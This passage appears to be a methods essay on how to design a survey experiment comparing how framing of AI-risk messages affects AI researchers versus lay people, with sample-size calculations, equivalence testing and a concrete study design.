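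The larger limitation is that the result describes only the four messages tested. Suppose the gap between lay people and researchers varies from message to message with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With four messages, the estimated gap for messages in general would then have a standard error of 0.75 points even with infinitely many respondents, and only adding messages could reduce it.

### Combining studies

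Several small surveys can be pooled to replace one large one. Detecting a gap of 2.5 points requires a standard error of 0.89, and a survey the size of Dreksler and colleagues' has a standard error of 2.7. Since the variance of the pooled estimate is inversely proportional to the number of surveys, about nine would be enough. Each survey has to include both groups, or the estimated gap will also reflect differences between the surveys' questions. The surveys should also run at about the same time, since researchers' views on AI change quickly.

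A hierarchical model is a way to combine messages or surveys without assuming that they all have the same gap. It treats the gaps as similar but not identical and pulls each estimate towards the average:

adjusted gap = w × the message's own gap + (1 − w) × average gap

Here w = v/(v + s²), where v is the variance of the true gaps between messages and s is the standard error of the message's estimated gap. If the true gaps have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and s is 3, w is 2.25/(2.25 + 9), or 0.2. If the average gap is 2 points, a message with an estimated gap of 6 points has an adjusted gap of 2 + 0.2 × (6 − 2), or 2.8 points.

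This protects against mistaking a lucky sample for evidence that one message is special. But it also pulls a message that really is special towards the average. With only four messages, the model can barely estimate how much the gaps vary, so its answer will depend on the experimenter's assumptions. The model also adds no data, so estimating the average gap precisely still requires a large sample of researchers.

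### What a larger sample can't fix

Researchers' estimates of extinction risk are often close to zero, which leaves little room to fall. Suppose a reassuring message lowers everyone's estimate by 5 points, or to zero for anyone who starts below 5%. Lay people all start above 5%, so their estimates fall by 5 points. Half of the researchers start at 15% and fall by 5 points, while the other half start at 1% and fall by 1. The average fall among researchers is 3 points, so the effect looks 40% smaller even though nobody resisted the message. Surveying more researchers would only make this misleading figure more precise.

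Converting answers to log-odds helps with low estimates but not with answers of 0%, which have no finite log-odds. A question on which both groups start near the middle of the scale would be better. Asking how acceptable it would be to release an AI system would probably work, and a small pilot survey could check this.

The two groups' answers may also vary by different amounts. If wording moves both groups by 5 points, but the standard deviation is 25 among lay people and 15 among researchers, the standardised effects are 0.20 and 0.33. Researchers would then look easier to sway only because they agree with each other more. Comparing effects in points avoids this mistake.

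Low response rates limit the sample and can also distort it. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found working email addresses for 18,459 researchers, and 15% of them took part in the survey. The following year, 6% of the researchers whom Dreksler and colleagues invited took part. Both surveys offered $50. At those rates, getting 3,140 researchers would take between 21,000 and 51,000 invitations, which is more than the number of working addresses Grace and colleagues could find.

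Response rates can be higher among people who already care about the subject. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) invited 826 experts on AI risk directly, and 20% completed the survey. But it required them to have worked or published on AI risk or governance, so they are the people most likely to have already heard every argument in the experiment.

People who respond to a survey can also differ from those who don't. Grace and colleagues looked up 369 participants and 589 non-participants, and found that the share working in industry was 61% as large among participants as among non-participants. If wording affects industry researchers differently from academics, the estimate will be wrong however many academics respond.

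Senior researchers are even scarcer. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) reports a survey that 2,385 people completed. About half of the academics were PhD students, and about 15% of respondents had recently been area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers. To test with one question whether wording moves senior researchers 2.5 points less than junior ones, an experimenter would need 12,560 researchers if half were senior, and about 24,600 if 15% were. Recruiting additional senior researchers would therefore help much more than recruiting additional researchers of any seniority.

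### How to show that there is no difference

Showing that researchers and lay people respond alike requires an equivalence test, because a non-significant gap between them isn't enough. The experimenter first decides how large a gap would matter, for example 2 points in either direction. Two tests, one for each direction, then check whether the data rule out a gap that large or larger. If both succeed at the 5% level, the groups are equivalent for practical purposes. This happens when the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −2 and 2.

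The experimenter has to choose the margin before seeing the data, because almost any result is "equivalent" if the margin is wide enough. In the 2023 survey, adding bias in AI models to the examples of safety research changed researchers' answers by 0.03 standard deviations. With 1,329 people, the 90% interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.06, so the two versions are equivalent with a margin of 0.2 standard deviations but not with a margin of 0.1.

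Showing that the effect is equivalent in the two groups takes more people than showing that it is half as large in researchers. If the true gap is zero, a test with a margin of 2 points has 80% power when the margin is 2.93 standard errors. With one question per person, that takes 10,700 researchers and as many lay people, or 5,350 researchers if the number of lay people is unlimited.

### A concrete design

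A workable experiment could recruit 2,000 researchers who have published at the leading machine learning conferences in the past two years, including at least 800 senior ones. It would also need 8,000 lay people from a national panel. More lay people would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty would come from the smaller sample of researchers. Another 2,000 people with technical degrees who have never worked on AI would help separate the effect of knowing about AI from that of technical training in general.

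Conferences are the best route to senior researchers. The AAAI-26 organisers surveyed authors, reviewers and area chairs through the conference's review process, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports 5,834 responses, though one person could give several. Rewards of $50 each for 2,000 researchers would total $100,000.

Everyone would fill in a short form a week before the experiment, so that the messages can't affect how people describe their own knowledge. Each meaning of expertise needs its own measure:

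| Meaning | Measure |
|---|---|
| Field knowledge | A ten-question test on how neural networks learn and fail |
| Numeracy | A test hard enough that many researchers make mistakes |
| Seniority | Years since starting a PhD, citations, and service as an area chair |
| Familiarity with AI risk arguments | Explaining five arguments in a sentence each, with one made-up name to catch people who overclaim |

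The form would also ask how sure people are of their views on AI risk, to check whether firm opinions explain any gap.

In the experiment, each person would see one version of each of eight short items, in random order, and answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Four items would use equivalence frames. Two of these would give figures that researchers use at work, such as the share of dangerous outputs that a safety filter catches (90%) or misses (10%). The other two would give either the chance of catastrophe or the chance of avoiding it. The remaining four items would use emphasis frames, such as a case for testing AI systems before release that stresses either extinction or lost jobs. Two of these would use familiar arguments and two would use arguments written for the study.

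The last question would ask for the probability of extinction, either as a percentage or as "1 in X" with the odds of other rare events as examples. It would come last so that these examples can't affect the other answers. The experimenter would analyse it separately, in log-odds, with a rule for answers of zero fixed in advance.

With a standard deviation of 25 points, each item would measure the gap with a standard error of 1.25 points, and the average of four items would have one of about 0.6. The experimenter would calculate that average separately for equivalence and emphasis frames. Taking the gap as the lay effect minus the researchers' effect, these rules would settle the result:

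| Result | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | The 95% interval for the gap is entirely above zero | 2.5 points (1.3 to 3.7) |
| No change | The 90% interval lies entirely between −2 and 2 points | 0.3 points (−0.7 to 1.3) |
| Growth | The 95% interval is entirely below zero | −2.0 points (−3.2 to −0.8) |
| Undecided | Anything else | 1.1 points (95% interval −0.1 to 2.3) |

If wording shifts lay people's judgments by 5 points and researchers' by half as much, the experiment would find shrinkage about 98% of the time. If the effects are equal, it would find no change about 88% of the time. If the researchers' effect is only a quarter smaller, it would find shrinkage about 52% of the time. None of these results would mean much if the wording hardly affected lay people, so the experimenter should pilot the items on both groups and replace any that affect neither.

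Seniority would still be hard to study. With 800 senior and 1,200 junior researchers, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between their framing effects only if it were at least about 3.2 points, more than half of the assumed lay effect.

If there is a gap, the experimenter can check which kind of expertise explains it by comparing researchers and lay people with similar familiarity or numeracy. Few lay people will match researchers on field knowledge, so the test of field knowledge would rely mostly on differences among researchers. The experimenter can use the two new arguments to separately test whether researchers resist the familiar ones only because they have already heard them.
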